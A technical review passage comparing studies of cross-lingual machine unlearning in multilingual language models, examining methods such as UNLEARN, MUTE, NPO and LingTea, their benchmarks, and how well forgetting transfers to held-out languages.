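*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared UNLEARN, the method behind the cTOFU results described earlier, with six others. The weight changes UNLEARN learns from the forget set amount to a few important directions, which together form a subspace. UNLEARN first removes any overlap between this subspace and those of control tasks, a step called discrimination, and then removes the remaining directions from the weights by projection.

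A two-dimensional example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose the forget data's direction is $f=(3,4)$ and retained knowledge uses the direction $r=(1,0)$. The part of $f$ that lies along $r$ is $(f\cdot r)\,r=(3,0)$. Removing it leaves $(0,4)$, and a change in that direction doesn't affect anything that depends only on $r$. Real weight matrices have thousands of dimensions, and the directions are rarely this easy to separate.

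The experiments used TOFU's 10 percent forget set in the same seven versions as cTOFU, including romanised Hindi and Chinese. The models were Llama 2, 3 and 4, the related models Mistral, Mixtral and Magistral from the company Mistral, and Aya 23, which its developers trained for many languages from the start. The forget-quality figures for English unlearning match those in the cTOFU paper, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

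The table shows results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. FLAT trains only on the forget set. The pass mark for forget quality is again 0.1.

| Method | Utility in English | Forget quality in English | Utility in Spanish | Forget quality in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.623 | below 0.001 | 0.592 | below 0.001 |
| GradDiff | 0.587 | below 0.001 | 0.048 | below 0.001 |
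| NPO | 0.230 | 0.029 | 0.094 | below 0.001 |
| FLAT | 0.610 | 0.084 | 0.417 | below 0.001 |
| UNLEARN | 0.605 | 0.257 | 0.511 | 0.197 |

Only UNLEARN passed in either language. It reduced utility in Spanish by about 14 percent, much less than the other methods did. The results were similar for Mixtral and Aya 23, and for unlearning in Spanish and testing in English.

UNLEARN's lead is probably partly due to weak baselines. On the 5 percent forget set, Lizzo and Heck report a utility of 0.23 for NPO with Llama 3, while Fan and colleagues reached 0.57 with the older Llama 2. Lizzo and Heck may have run NPO without a retain loss or with harsher settings. GradDiff's Spanish utility of 0.048 is also surprisingly low. When Farashah and colleagues ran GradDiff in English, the probability of retained French answers fell only slightly, although their forget set covered two authors instead of twenty.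 A very low score on just one part of the utility measure could also explain much of the drop.

UNLEARN itself failed in Spanish on Llama 2 and Mistral, even when the forget examples were in Spanish. Lizzo and Heck attribute this to the models' poor Spanish, which they think made the models overfit to the Spanish facts during fine-tuning. That explanation is plausible for Llama 2, whose Spanish utility was 0.05 before unlearning, but less so for Mistral, which scored 0.66 in Spanish, about the same as in English.

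### One source language against many

In the cTOFU results, UNLEARN with English as the only source language passed in Spanish and Italian but failed in native-script Hindi and Chinese. From Llama 3 to the newer Llama 4, forget quality rose from 0.040 to 0.085 in native-script Hindi, still short of a pass, but fell from 0.174 to 0.095 in romanised Hindi.

Lizzo and Heck then unlearned in every language but one and tested the model in the language they had left out. The table gives forget quality for some of these runs. The last column shows the result of unlearning in the test language itself.

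| Test language and model | English alone | Best other single language | All other languages | The language itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 4 | 0.204 | 0.218 (Italian) | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| Spanish, Aya 23 | 0.248 | 0.248 (English) | 0.165 | 0.272 |
| Italian, Magistral | 0.211 | 0.211 (English) | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| Hindi, Llama 4 | 0.085 | 0.085 (romanised Hindi) | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Hindi, Aya 23 | 0.040 | 0.178 (romanised Hindi) | 0.201 | 0.194 |
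| Chinese, Magistral | 0.021 | 0.127 (romanised Chinese) | 0.141 | 0.181 |
| Chinese, Aya 23 | 0.046 | 0.116 (romanised Chinese) | 0.124 | 0.124 |

They report an improvement over single-language unlearning for every held-out language. But in their own figures, forget quality for Spanish in Aya 23 was lower after unlearning in all the other languages than after unlearning in English alone, and Italian in Magistral showed no improvement over English alone.

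The improvements in Hindi and Chinese matter more, because English alone had failed there. However, Lizzo and Heck count the romanised versions as separate languages, so the runs that held out Hindi probably included romanised Hindi. In Aya 23 and Magistral, the romanised version alone did nearly as well as all the other languages together, so most of the benefit may have come from including the same language in another script. In Llama 4, by contrast, no single language was enough for a pass in Hindi.

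Most of these differences are also too small to interpret. Lizzo and Heck report Mixtral's forget quality after unlearning and testing in English as 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another. If the same experiment can produce both figures, a difference of 0.1 between two conditions may mean little. Above the threshold, a higher forget quality doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot more.

Adding source languages helped preserve utility. Llama 4's utility in Hindi was 0.474 before unlearning, 0.369 after unlearning in English and 0.413 after unlearning in all the other languages. The damage was greater in Chinese, where Magistral's utility fell from 0.532 to 0.272 after unlearning in all the other languages, and to 0.299 even when the forget examples were in Chinese.

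### Does the model have an "interlingua"?

Lizzo and Heck conclude that the models store facts mainly in a shared, language-independent subspace, which they call an interlingua. They base this partly on the transfer results and partly on a more direct experiment, in which they computed UNLEARN's subspace for each language and divided it into the part common to all languages and a residual specific to that language. When they removed the common part, the model forgot the facts in every language and kept most of its utility. When they removed one language's residual, the model forgot the facts in that language, lost a little utility there and barely changed in the others.

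The experiment is good evidence that some weight directions affect recall in all the tested languages, but weaker evidence that the fact itself is in those directions. Removing either the common part or the residual stopped a language from producing the fact, so the model seems to need both. The common part could hold the birthplace or something else that recall requires, such as the ability to recognise the author's name. Many names in a translated benchmark also stay the same or nearly the same across languages, which would create overlap without any shared representation of meaning.

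Two controls would help. The first would remove a random subspace of the same size, to check that the effect isn't just damage to the model. The second would remove the common subspace of a different group of authors. If the model then forgot the original authors too, the subspace would have more to do with answering this kind of question than with particular facts.

English unlearning failed in Hindi, which also limits how useful the interlingua is in practice. If most of the fact were in a shared subspace that could be found from English data, removing the English subspace should have worked for Hindi too. Lizzo and Heck found the common part by comparing the subspaces of all the languages, which requires the forget set in every language. An engineer who had those translations could train on them instead. It would be more useful to compute the common part from two or three languages, remove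 it and test the model in the others.

### Picking a single layer

MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) was the method in which the choice of source languages seemed to make almost no difference. Li and colleagues designed it to find a layer where languages overlap, using two measures, and update only that layer.

The measure of alignment is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For one layer, the hidden states of $N$ questions in language $j$ form a matrix $H_j$ with one row per question. The product $K_j=H_jH_j^{\top}$ is then a table of how similar each question is to every other. CKA compares the tables for two languages:

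$$\text{CKA}(j,k)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K_j,K_k)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K_j,K_j)\,\text{HSIC}(K_k,K_k)}}$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when two tables have the same pattern. For example, CKA is high when two questions about acids are close together and far from one about gases in both English and Hindi. The layer's alignment score is the average CKA over all pairs of languages.

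The other measure, the linguistic regions development score (LRDS), comes from Zeng and colleagues. For pairs of texts with different meanings, it is the average similarity of same-language pairs minus that of different-language pairs. A score near zero means that the model's representations of two unrelated texts are no more similar when the texts share a language.

A layer qualifies if its alignment is at least the average over all layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest LRDS of any layer. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, the average alignment was 0.647 and the lowest LRDS was 0.0039. With $\alpha=2.5$, layers 8 to 23 qualified.

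Applying the rule takes a good deal of judgement. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by looking at each model's curve, which gave 2.5 for Llama, 4.4 for BLOOM and 1.5 for Qwen 2.5. They also say in one place that the measurements cover all supported languages and in another that they cover only the source languages. This matters when translations are scarce, because covering all supported languages requires parallel questions in the held-out ones.

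Li and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to the chosen layers. For RMU and SimNPO, they used the earliest qualifying layer where alignment peaks, which was layer 9 in Llama. SLUG (Single Layer Unlearning Gradient) computes a gradient once and takes one large step, and in this version it changes only the layer's attention weights. The stated rule for SLUG is to use the deepest qualifying layer, which would be layer 23, but they used layer 20.

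### Training on 609 chemistry questions

The forget set consisted of 203 high-school chemistry questions, each in English, Spanish and Portuguese, for a total of 609 examples. Chemistry stood in for hazardous knowledge, and the retain set consisted of history and law questions. Before unlearning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on both kinds of questions in every language of the study. Llama had therefore also learned the chemistry answers in German, French, Hindi and Italian, so forgetting in those languages is a fairly demanding test of transfer.

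The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent, averaged over the three source languages and the four held-out languages.

| Method and layer | Chemistry, source | Chemistry, held-out | History and law, source | History and law, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.0 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| RMU, layer 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| RMU, layer 9 (chosen) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
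| RMU, layer 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| RMU, layer 30 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| SimNPO, layer 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 74.3 | 50.0 |
| SimNPO, layer 9 (chosen) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO, layer 30 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 50.3 |
| SLUG, layer 20 (chosen) | 40.7 | 31.5 | 41.3 | 24.0 |

With RMU, the results depended on which layer was updated, as Li and colleagues had predicted. An update to layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but also nearly all the history and law answers in the held-out languages. An update to layer 30 had almost no effect on any of the three subjects. Updates to layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages and preserved most of the other answers.

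The results with SimNPO support the layer selection less well. Layer 3 is well outside the qualifying range, yet updating it removed almost as much chemistry as updating layer 9 and preserved slightly more history and law in the held-out languages. The damage from changing an early layer may therefore come more from how RMU scrambles activations than from the layer's position. SLUG worked poorly at the layer chosen for it, and at layer 9 it reduced both subjects to zero.

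The Qwen results are a bigger problem for the selection rule. Layers 19 to 24 qualified, and Li and colleagues chose layer 19. The table averages accuracy over 12 languages, nine of them held out, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

| Qwen 2.5, RMU | Within the qualifying range? | Chemistry (%) | History and law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 42.6 | 14.8 |
| Layer 2 | No | 0.3 | 4.9 |
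| Layer 12 | No | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Layer 19 (chosen) | Yes | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| Layer 23 | Yes | 33.7 | 14.0 |

Unlearning at layer 12 removed far more chemistry knowledge than unlearning at layer 19, and it lowered history and law scores by only 1.6 points more. Layer 23, Li and colleagues' example of a layer that is too deep, is inside their own qualifying range. In Qwen, then, the two measures identified the wrong part of the model. An engineer would have done better to try several middle layers and compare the results.

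BLOOM adds little evidence either way, because fine-tuning raised its accuracy to only about 14 percent in chemistry and about 8 percent in history and law. Updating either layer 2 or the chosen layer 5 removed nearly all the chemistry answers and lowered accuracy on the other subjects by less than 2 points.

Li and colleagues' comparison with ordinary unlearning also doesn't isolate the benefit of using one layer, because it changes the unlearning method as well as the layers. They ran gradient ascent on all layers with the same three source languages. At a high learning rate, average accuracy fell to 1 percent in chemistry and 20 percent in history and law. At a low learning rate, the figures were 56 and 62 percent. MUTE with RMU had a much better trade-off than either, with 1 percent in chemistry and 55 percent in history and law. To isolate the effect of the layer, they would need to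 run RMU or SimNPO on all layers with equally careful tuning. They also chose the training settings by performance at the target layer, which gives that layer an advantage, although they report that other settings didn't fix the poor results at the deep layers.

### Removed answers or broken ones?

Li and colleagues used the same questions for fine-tuning, choosing the layer and testing. They argue that this isn't data leakage, because the aim is to measure how far accuracy falls from a deliberately high level. That is reasonable if the claim is only that the model stopped giving the answers it had learned. Showing that it lost hazardous chemistry knowledge would also require testing it on new chemistry questions, because a model that had forgotten only the answers to these 203 questions might answer new ones as well as before.

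Li and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the knowledge was gone from inside the model. This technique converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it came from the final layer. Averaged over the seven languages, the probability of the correct chemistry answer was 27.7 percent after fine-tuning and 1.1 percent after RMU at layer 9. The probability of correct history and law answers barely changed. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge was actually removed.

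The drop is too large to support that reading. Before fine-tuning, the same probability was 22.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected if probability were spread evenly over four options. A model that had only lost its chemistry knowledge should return to about that level. At 1.1 percent, the model probably puts little weight on any of the four options. RMU also deliberately scrambles the layer's activations, so the logit lens would find little there even if the knowledge survived elsewhere in the model.

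A retain-only oracle, which could be the same model fine-tuned only on history and law in all seven languages, would give a better target. It would be able to answer multiple-choice questions and would still have whatever chemistry it learned in pretraining, so it would almost certainly score above zero.

### Where ordinary unlearning acts

Xiang and colleagues found signs that ordinary unlearning leaves the parts of a model that languages share largely unchanged, which would strengthen the case for targeting them. They gave Qwen2.5 the same questions in English and four other languages, before and after unlearning, and measured how similar the hidden states were across languages at each layer. Unlearning barely changed this similarity in the early and middle layers. The clear changes appeared in the later layers, where the model produces its answer.

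They infer that ordinary unlearning mostly suppresses the expression of a fact and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. This could help explain why forgetting in their experiments often transferred weakly to languages other than the one used for unlearning. An update that mainly affects how the model produces German answers is unlikely to affect Russian ones.

Xiang and colleagues also projected the hidden states onto the two directions in which they varied most. For Chinese questions, the hidden states of the fine-tuned and unlearned models were clearly separate as early as layer 10. For English questions they overlapped more, but the two models' representations of the same question were still some distance apart. Unlearning therefore changes the middle layers, even if it preserves the similarity between languages there. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure in these models,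 because even unrelated questions score high.

These results and MUTE's can both be true because the two studies changed different parts of the model. Xiang and colleagues updated the whole model and found that its hidden states changed mainly in later layers, which can reflect many small weight changes in earlier layers. When Li and colleagues updated a single layer close to the output, layer 30, it had no effect.

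In a worst-case test, Xiang and colleagues recovered 50 percent of the suppressed knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. They had suppressed it with DPO, gradient ascent and NPO, so the figures don't apply directly to UNLEARN or MUTE. Changing a shared component might make recovery harder, but neither method's paper reports a recovery test. MUTE leaves 31 of Llama's 32 layers unchanged, so anything those layers store about chemistry is still in the model.

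A convincing recovery test would apply the same recovery attempt to the unlearned model and to a retain-only oracle. Afterwards, the unlearned model should produce no more of the forgotten answers than the oracle does. The attempt should also recover answers from a model that went through ordinary unlearning, since a weak attempt would fail against any method.

The comparison has to hold in the held-out languages as well as the source languages. If UNLEARN or MUTE removes a shared representation, recovery should fail in every language. If recovery succeeded in Hindi but not in English, the method would have suppressed access from the source languages and left the fact in the model.

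## Forgetting in languages that were never trained on

A deletion request usually applies to every language a model can answer in, including those without a translated forget set. Even unlearning in many languages at once doesn't guarantee that the model forgets the facts in the rest, and it may also remove knowledge that the model should keep in other languages.

### Tracking one fact across languages

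Separate scores for German and Bengali don't show whether an unlearned model still answers the same forget questions in both languages. If it answers half of the questions in each language, the two halves may cover the same facts or different ones. If they cover different facts, someone who asks in both languages can still recover all the facts.

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) follow each fact across languages. They invented 200 people with 19 facts each and wrote the 3,800 question-and-answer pairs in ten languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the facts in English, Chinese, German, Russian, Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil and Albanian, then applied unlearning in the same eight languages. They used Afrikaans and Spanish only for testing, so the model could state the facts in those languages only if the knowledge had spread from the other eight.

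Their knowledge persistence score starts with the forget facts that the model doesn't state in a base language $b$, and measures how many of them it still states in another language $c$:

$$\text{persistence}(b,c)=\frac{\text{forget facts missing in } b \text{ but still stated in } c}{\text{forget facts missing in } b}$$

The final score for a base language is this value averaged over the comparison languages, and lower is better. In the invented example below, the model went through unlearning in English, German and Bengali, with Spanish held out. A 1 means the model still states the fact.

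| Fact | Set | English | German | Bengali | Spanish | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's birthplace | Forget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ana's job | Forget | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ana's hobby | Forget | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ana's pet | Forget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Ben's job | Retain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Ben's hobby | Retain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

With Bengali as the base language, three of Ana's facts are missing. The model still outputs one of them in English and two in German, so persistence in the other source languages is (0.33 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.50. Persistence in Spanish is 0.33. With English as the base language, two facts are missing, and persistence is 0.25 in the other source languages and 0 in Spanish.

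The persistence score can understate the risk because it is an average. Here it is 50 percent, but two of the three facts missing in Bengali (67 percent) survive in at least one other source language. The gap could be wider with eight languages. A model that outputs gibberish would also get a perfect score of 0, so the persistence score should be paired with a metric that takes retained facts into account.

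That companion is the knowledge separability score. A fact's forgetting score is the share of languages in which the model doesn't state it (the last column of the example gives this for the source languages). Separability is the chance that a randomly chosen forget fact has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting as half. In the example, the forget fact scores higher in five of the eight possible pairs and ties in two, so separability is (5 + 1)/8 = 0.75. A perfect result is 1, and 0.5 means the model treats both sets alike. This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups.

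Hwang and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high only if the facts with the highest forgetting scores are mostly ones that the model should have forgotten. This second measure matters because the forget set has only 38 facts, compared with 3,762 retained ones. Wrongly forgetting 5 percent of the retained facts would affect 188 facts, about five times the size of the forget set, but would barely lower the first measure.

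### What persisted after NPO

The table gives persistence scores after NPO in all eight source languages, for forget sets of 1, 3 and 5 percent. In each pair, the first figure is for Afrikaans and Spanish and the second is for the other seven source languages.

| Base language | 1 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.36 |
| German | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.30 |
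| Tamil | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.44 | 0.19 / 0.40 |
| English | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.17 |
| Average of all eight | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.37 | 0.15 / 0.31 |

At 3 percent, a fact missing in Bengali is still present 41 percent of the time in another source language and 20 percent of the time in a held-out one. For a fact missing in English, the figures are 17 and 5 percent, so English is the more informative language to test first. These results don't show whether English works as a pivot, because every run used forget examples in all eight languages.

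More facts survive in languages with forget examples than in languages without them, probably because the model could state more facts in those languages before unlearning. Suppose it could state 90 of 100 facts in German, which had forget examples, but only 30 in Spanish, which had none. If unlearning removed half of each, 45 would survive in German and 15 in Spanish, although unlearning worked equally well in both.

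The results fit this explanation. Hwang and colleagues also report scores that appear to describe the model before unlearning. For the 3 percent forget set with Bengali as the base, these are 0.38 in the held-out languages and 0.89 in the other source languages, so NPO left about half of each. But these pre-unlearning scores cover only facts that the model had failed to learn in Bengali, and the fractions suggest that there were only four such facts. The gap between the two groups also nearly disappears in another model, Qwen3 4B, where persistence after NPO on the 1 percent set averaged 0.08 in held-out languages and 0.10 in source languages.

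Some of the surviving facts may be lucky guesses, and the experiment had no retain-only oracle to rule this out. Many attributes have about 20 possible values, which the model could learn from the retained people. Guessing among them would be right 5 percent of the time, so the English score of 0.05 in held-out languages may reflect no memory.

The separability scores are more discouraging. For the 1 percent forget set, NPO scored 0.91 in the source languages and 0.66 in the held-out ones, measured on the model's generated answers. For the 5 percent set, it scored only 0.59 and 0.56, so the model barely treated the forget facts differently from the retained ones, even in languages with forget examples.

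Hwang and colleagues' tuning contributes to this decline. They chose checkpoints by how well the model kept its retained facts, and used lower learning rates for larger forget sets. For NPO, the rate for the 5 percent forget set was about a third of the rate for the 1 percent set. The results show that a larger forget set is harder to remove with a similar loss of retained facts, but NPO might still be able to remove it with a greater loss.

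The results for pruning, which deletes parts of the network that respond strongly to the forget set, show why both separability measures are useful. For the 1 percent set, pruning nearly matched NPO on the ROC measure in the source languages (0.90 against 0.91) but scored only 0.08 on the precision–recall measure, against NPO's 0.48. It had also made the model forget many facts it was meant to retain. For the 5 percent set, pruning beat NPO on both the ROC measure (0.79 against 0.59) and the precision–recall measure (0.15 against 0.08).

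### A wider range of held-out languages

Afrikaans and Spanish are both Indo-European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Afrikaans is close to German, one of the source languages. In *μ²-Bench*, published in September 2026, Hwang and colleagues therefore used a more varied group of languages. They wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 250 invented people, covering facts such as their favourite animal or biggest fear, and translated all 5,000 into 11 other languages. The models learned the facts about 200 of these people. The other 50 were a comparison group for testing whether an attacker can tell which people were in the training data.

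| | Languages for learning and unlearning | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Urdu |
| Setting 2 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | English, Latvian, Korean, Urdu |

All the source languages use the Latin alphabet in Setting 1, and none do in Setting 2. Each held-out group has two languages from each script category and two from each resource level. Hwang and colleagues tested gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and LingTea on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. LingTea mixes distillation with ordinary training on retained text.

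With three sizes of forget set and seven measures, this gave 84 comparisons for each group of languages. LingTea came first in 58 comparisons for the source languages and 72 for the held-out languages. Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it, especially if forgetting has to reach held-out languages.

The next table compares LingTea with NPO on the 3 percent forget set. It shows the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answers, so a negative value means the probability rose. The source-language column is calculated from the published probabilities.

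| Model and setting | Method | Source languages | High-resource held-out | Low-resource held-out | Latin held-out | Non-Latin held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 | NPO | 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| | LingTea | 50 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 53 |
| Gemma, 2 | NPO | 12 | −6 | 2 | −6 | 1 |
| | LingTea | 27 | 11 | 29 | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen, 1 | NPO | 21 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| | LingTea | 83 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 84 |
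| Qwen, 2 | NPO | 26 | 21 | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| | LingTea | 64 | 71 | 45 | 59 | 56 |

In three of the four cases, NPO barely changed the held-out languages, but it had also caused little forgetting in the source languages that could transfer. In Gemma's Setting 1, the model still gave 99.8 percent of the correct answers in the source languages after NPO, compared with 92.1 percent after LingTea.

Forgetting wasn't consistently weaker for any resource level or script. On the 1 percent forget set, the probability fell more in held-out languages with Latin script than in the others in 11 of the 12 runs with standard methods. This included most of the Setting 2 runs, even though no source language there used the Latin alphabet. But on the 3 percent set, the pattern reversed for Gemma in Setting 2, and the judged answers didn't consistently show the pattern either. With only two languages in each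 category, one unusual language can determine the result.

### Does LingTea transfer better or just forget more?

Hwang and colleagues tuned every method so that the model kept about 90 percent of its original probability on retained facts in the source languages. The runs therefore did roughly the same damage to those facts, but they were not matched on how much they forgot. LingTea protects retained text well enough to allow harsher unlearning. For Qwen in Setting 2 with the 3 percent forget set, its learning rate was almost four times GradDiff's.

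This is an advantage for an engineer who wants as much forgetting as possible for a given loss of retained knowledge. But it doesn't show that the same amount of forgetting transfers better to untrained languages with LingTea. Testing that requires comparing the methods when they have produced about the same amount of forgetting in the source languages, as in the stopping rule of Skow and colleagues.

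In some runs on the 1 percent forget set, LingTea and a standard method happened to leave a similar probability in the source languages, and the table pairs these runs. "Stated" is the percentage of answers that a judge considered correct. Two of LingTea's held-out figures, the 54 for Gemma and the 18 for probability in Qwen, are calculated from the published drop rates.

| Model and setting | Method | Probability, source | Probability, held-out | Stated, source | Stated, held-out |
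|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 | NPO | 48 | 26 | 83 | 68 |
| | LingTea | 45 | 26 | 92 | 73 |
| Gemma, 2 | NPO | 55 | 43 | 80 | 69 |
| | LingTea | 54 | 17 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen, 1 | GradDiff | 41 | 24 | 48 | 23 |
| | LingTea | 42 | 18 | 43 | 18 |
| Qwen, 2 | GradDiff | 42 | 30 | 11 | 5 |
| | LingTea | 43 | 29 | 14 | 4 |

LingTea transferred much better than NPO for Gemma in Setting 2. It had a smaller lead over GradDiff for Qwen in Setting 1, and little or no advantage in the other two cases. The large lead for Gemma depends on the comparison with NPO. GradDiff left 56 percent of the answers intact in Gemma's held-out languages in Setting 2, almost the same as LingTea, though GradDiff had also forgotten slightly more in the source languages.

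Most of LingTea's lead in the full results probably comes from stronger forgetting, with better transfer in some cases. These comparisons cover only two people and 40 facts each, so they aren't conclusive. A better test would be to save many checkpoints from each run and compare methods at the same level of forgetting in the source languages.

Stronger forgetting can also overshoot. For Qwen in Setting 1 with the 3 percent forget set, LingTea reduced the held-out probability from 47 to 7 percent. On the benchmark's privacy measure, a score of 0 matches the oracle. The original model scored −60 and the unlearned model scored +75, so unlearning left the model further from the oracle, in the opposite direction.

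Held-out languages can also affect answers to questions in a source language. Before unlearning, one model correctly answered "wolves" to an English question about a person's biggest fear. After NPO, it answered in English but used the Spanish word *lobos*, a mild form of language confusion. The model could still produce the Spanish word even though it had neither learned nor unlearned the fact in Spanish.

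### Should forgetting always spread?

A model should forget personal data and hazardous knowledge in every language, but some removal requests cover only one. A publisher with rights only to the German translation of a book might ask a developer to remove the German text and leave the English original alone, in which case forgetting the English too would be a mistake.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 invented actors and directors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, with 20 facts per person. Each person appears in only one language, so the forget targets differ between languages. In one version of the task, the model must forget everything about some people. In the other, it must forget certain facts about a person, such as a phone number, and keep the rest.

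The table shows how closely Llama 3.2 1B's answers match the correct ones. The first figure in each pair is for forget questions and the second is for retained ones.

| Model | Whole people | Single facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 / 80.5 | 79.5 / 79.1 |
| Retain-only oracle | 29.2 / 86.3 | 31.3 / 83.6 |
| GradDiff | 63.8 / 91.1 | 77.2 / 75.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift | 38.1 / 75.2 | 64.6 / 63.8 |
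| "I don't know" training | 0.1 / 92.3 | 65.4 / 89.8 |

The methods distinguished between people far better than between facts about the same person. With the drift penalty, the model lost almost exactly as much on the facts it should have kept as on those it should have forgotten. Training on "I don't know" answers protected the retained facts but left most of the unwanted ones in place.

Savelli and colleagues combine the scores for all five languages and ask about each person only in that person's own language. Their results therefore don't show whether unlearning a German actor in German removes the same facts in French. With translated test questions, FAME could measure whether forgetting spreads between languages, and its separate sets of people would show whether unlearning in German also damages what the model knows about French actors.

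*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* defines the scope by language instead. Its benchmark, CLLPU, uses real events that occurred after Llama 3.1's release, with questions in ten languages. Each fact to forget has a closely matched fact to retain. One pair of topics is Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton, two storms from the same season. The model first learned all the facts in all ten languages, and each unlearning run then used forget and retain examples in one source language.

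The benchmark sets two goals and uses different topics for each. Universal forgetting requires the fact to disappear in every language, while confined forgetting requires it to disappear only in the source language. The second goal tests control rather than deletion, since the knowledge is meant to stay in the model. The table gives ROUGE-L scores averaged over all ten choices of source language, and "elsewhere" means the other nine languages.

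| Goal | Model | Forget facts, source | Forget facts, elsewhere | Retained facts, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| | Retain-only oracle | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| | GradDiff | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| | SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Confined | Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | GradDiff | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
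| | NPO | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| | SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* describes universal forgetting as incomplete because scores on the forget facts were higher in other languages than in the source language. But the average scores in other languages were all below the oracle's 0.21, so by that standard the models had forgotten too much. The clearest evidence of incomplete forgetting is in individual language pairs, which an average over 90 pairs obscures. After GradDiff in Bengali, the score on English forget questions was still 0.52, while GradDiff in English reduced the Bengali score to 0.01.

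No method confined forgetting to the source language. In the other languages, the highest score on forget facts was 0.18, compared with 0.81 before unlearning. Retained facts in those languages also fell, from 0.80 to 0.35 or less, so the low scores aren't mainly due to the forgetting of specific facts spreading too far. With SimNPO, retained facts in the source language still scored 0.81, the same pattern as in the Arabic run described earlier.

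Language confusion could lower ROUGE-L too, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The benchmark also compares answers by meaning with a multilingual embedding model, and this score fell from 0.89 to 0.67 for retained facts elsewhere after SimNPO. If the answers had been correct but in another language, the score should have fallen much less.

The training also didn't penalize forgetting the target facts in the other nine languages, because the retain set didn't include them in those languages. The results therefore show that ordinary unlearning doesn't stay within one language by default, but not that confinement is impossible. That still has to be tested with a retain set that includes the facts in the other languages.

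General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. In the confined setting, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the Belebele reading test only from 81 to 79 percent, but reduced the score on matched retained facts in the source language from 0.83 to 0.08.

### Choosing held-out languages for a test

The choice of test languages can decide whether unlearning appears to transfer. For example, three of the four held-out languages in each *μ²-Bench* setting are Indo-European, so the benchmark provides little evidence about most other families. An engineer can get broader coverage by varying script, family and resource level separately. The following selection would suit a model that underwent unlearning in English, German and Spanish, which are all Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet.

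| Relation to the source languages | More training text | Less training text |
|---|---|---|
| Same script, same family | French | Afrikaans |
| Same script, different family | Turkish | Swahili |
| Different script, same family | Russian | Armenian |
| Different script, different family | Chinese | Tamil |

Comparing French with Russian gives some indication of the effect of script, and comparing French with Turkish gives some indication of the effect of language family. The pairs in each row help show whether a difference comes from the amount of training text. One language per cell is only a starting point, since Turkish differs from French in many ways besides family. Adding a second language to each cell would show whether a pattern holds for more than one language.

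The selection also includes Russian and Chinese, which were consistently among the worst languages in the 174-language experiments. If the source languages already include one of these, the engineer should add others in which earlier runs of the same model left facts accessible. Languages written in two scripts need a test in each script. The test should also include languages with many users, even if they add nothing to the design.

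Before unlearning, the engineer should check that the model can produce the facts in each candidate language. Qwen produced only 27 percent of the forget facts in the held-out languages of Setting 2, compared with 79 percent for Gemma, so unlearning had much less to remove. If the model can produce almost none of the facts in a language, another language from the same cell would be a better test of transfer. The excluded language still needs questions that allow an answer in a source language.

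The number of facts matters as much as the number of languages. If the model still recalls 20 percent of the forget facts in a language, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 40 facts and under 6 with 200. A test using facts about two people can therefore detect a large leak but can't reliably rank eight languages. Each language also needs questions about retained facts, so that the engineer can tell forgetting from general damage.

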